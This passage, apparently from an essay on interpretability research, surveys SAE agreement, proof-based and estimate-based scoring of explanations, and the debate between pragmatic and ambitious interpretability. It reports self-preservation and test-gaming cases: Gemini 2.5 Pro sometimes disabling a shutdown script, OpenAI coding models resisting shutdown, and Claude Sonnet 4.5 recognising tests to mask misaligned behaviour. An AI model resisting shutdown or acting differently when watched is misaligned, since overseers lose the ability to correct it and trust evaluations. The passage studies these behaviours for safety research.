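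Separately trained SAEs show some agreement even without this kind of training. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) describes work by Lan and colleagues, who matched features from SAEs trained on different models and found statistically significant similarity in almost every layer, with the most in the middle layers. But statistically significant similarity can be far from complete, and according to Ognev and colleagues, such matching pairs only a minority of features.

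If natural units exist, separately trained SAE dictionaries should agree more as the methods improve. If the overlap stays partial even with much better training, that will suggest that natural units don't exist, or at least that SAEs are the wrong way to find them. The same test applies to an inventory of weight components. Goodfire's decomposition repeatedly found about 10,000 parts in its small model, but the parts changed with the seed. If that continues with better training, or if the number of parts found in larger models grows with the capacity the decomposition is allowed, the inventory won't be a fixed, finite table.

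### Scoring explanations by what they prove

Researchers may not need to agree on units if they can measure how good a whole explanation is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this by turning an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy.

Suppose a network has to name the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Running it on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. If a researcher knows that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it, a proof might only need to compare numbers two at a time, which gives 64^2, or 4,096, pairs. The shorter proof has to allow for some error, so it will usually guarantee a lower accuracy than the network has. An explanation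 therefore gets two scores, one for how short its proof is and one for how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for small transformers trained on this kind of task and checked them on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations of the mechanism gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the approach can assess mechanistic explanations from any source, including SAEs and circuits. The approach gives the field a clear target, though not a finite table to fill.

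The main obstacle is that small errors with no useful pattern build up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this happens with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that uses a single set of features for several layers. If ε is the limit on the error at a layer, then

ε_ℓ = K_ℓ ε_{ℓ−1} + t_ℓ

where K_ℓ is the most by which layer ℓ can magnify an earlier error and t_ℓ limits the new error that arises there. If every layer could double the error, twelve layers would multiply it by 4,096 even if no new errors appeared. For a small story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but none for the full model.

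Part of the new error comes from features affecting one another inside the MLP. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the layer's performance. Penalizing interactions during training raised this to about 60% but somewhat reduced accuracy. These results suggest that a list of features would leave out much of what the model does, unless researchers can find features that interact much less.

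#### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC uses a looser standard than proof. It asks for an estimate of a model's accuracy based on reasoning about the model's structure, and compares this with testing random inputs using the same amount of computation. For the 10-weight model, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would otherwise have needed tens of thousands of samples.

ARC also defines full understanding. It adds up, in bits, the surprising facts an explanation relies on and whatever remains surprising afterwards. A fact with a 50% chance of being true by luck counts as 1 bit. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into training the model. In the 10-weight model, checking the signs and sizes of the weights came to 14 bits, four comparisons between regions added 4, and two pairs of nearly equal numbers added about 22.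 ARC thinks the total of about 40 is plausibly as low as it should be.

The definition lets researchers tell when they have finished, even without a list of 64 boxes. But the largest model ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has only 32 weights. In the 432-weight model, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 units do, including one that keeps track of the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the approximation errors become harder to ignore. ARC says that just matching random testing on this model would be a major breakthrough.

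Measuring explanations this way would seem unlikely to work for language models if useful guarantees or estimates kept requiring about as much computation as testing the inputs directly, even for models that researchers otherwise seemed to understand.

### A short list of safety questions

People could also make the table finite by writing a fixed list of yes-or-no questions for it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he wants interpretability researchers to study real examples of worrying behaviour and tell people "should we be concerned or not". The list might include whether a model can tell when it is being tested, or whether it has a hidden goal.

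The DeepMind team showed that such questions can sometimes be answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and had been told that it would shut down after asking for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script instead. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, rather than trying to preserve itself. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied. In follow-up work, Palisade, another research group, found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation for Gemini can't be assumed to hold for other models.

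The team got this answer by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt, without looking at its activations. A table of safety questions may therefore be a good goal for AI safety without being specific to interpretability.

A model may be honest in one situation and deceptive in another, so a single "no" on the list can stand for an enormous number of untested prompts. The list may also leave out something important. Nirenberg's group could recognise the unexpected methionine as a surplus answer because the number of triplets was fixed, but safety researchers have no fixed number of questions. If a model passed every question and then caused serious harm in a way that none of them covered, the list would have failed.

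### Should researchers still aim for a complete account?

Lindsey and colleagues expect to need a patchwork of tools rather than one complete description. They suggest measuring progress by how long researchers take to get from noticing a new behaviour to a correct, tested explanation of it. This seems a sensible way to judge a patchwork, since the failure of any single tool is weak evidence about the rest. Their expectation of a patchwork would look much less convincing if one set of units turned out to explain models well at several levels.

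#### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's team went further and gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety and then a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that should track progress on that problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only when those fail. For open-ended exploration, the team recommends checking after about two weeks whether the work has led to a testable result. Nanda (2025) presented the same change in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

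The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team acknowledges that such a direction could also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but doesn't think this happened here.

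The team gives several reasons for thinking complete reverse-engineering is still far away:

- SAEs and similar dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away.
- Models can repair themselves when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of interventions harder to read.
- Models increasingly work over many steps and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain.

The team replies "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes" to the objection that this is just giving up. It still wants some researchers to pursue the ambitious goal, and says it would welcome a complicated method that clearly did better on an important task. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs.

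If detailed reverse-engineering repeatedly outperformed simple methods on the proxy tasks, that would count against the pragmatic programme. So would a serious failure in a deployed model that had seemed under control based on those tasks.

#### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares it to using a debugger, which can show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong, whereas printing a few values gives only scattered clues. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on future models.

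Gao admits nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can measure progress without one. For example, they can replace a feature's real activations with the ones its written explanation predicts, and see whether the model still works. On the strictest tests of this kind, every current method scores zero. Gao takes this to mean the field has plenty of room to improve, and proposes an "interpretable GPT-1" as a goal.

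Interpretability has progressed on simple tasks. A well-known 2022 circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, since the group trained its models to be easy to interpret.

One commenter replied that full human understanding is impossible because AI models contain too much of the world's detail. Letting a person look up one answer at a time doesn't fully solve this, because to be certain of the answer, they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. The commenter would accept strong but imperfect arguments, but asked why anyone would still call that ambitious. This objection is good against demanding certainty, but weaker against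 Gao's practical proposal to raise the standard step by step.

ARC published *AlgZoo* partly in response to this debate. It thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. GPT-1 has about 117 million weights, roughly 270,000 times as many as the 432-weight model that ARC couldn't fully explain. ARC's standard is stricter than most of the tests Gao has in mind, so an interpretable GPT-1 in Gao's sense could come before a full explanation of the 432-weight model. But if researchers still can't explain models with a few hundred weights after several more years of serious effort, it will be hard to keep believing that a complete account of a large language model is within reach.
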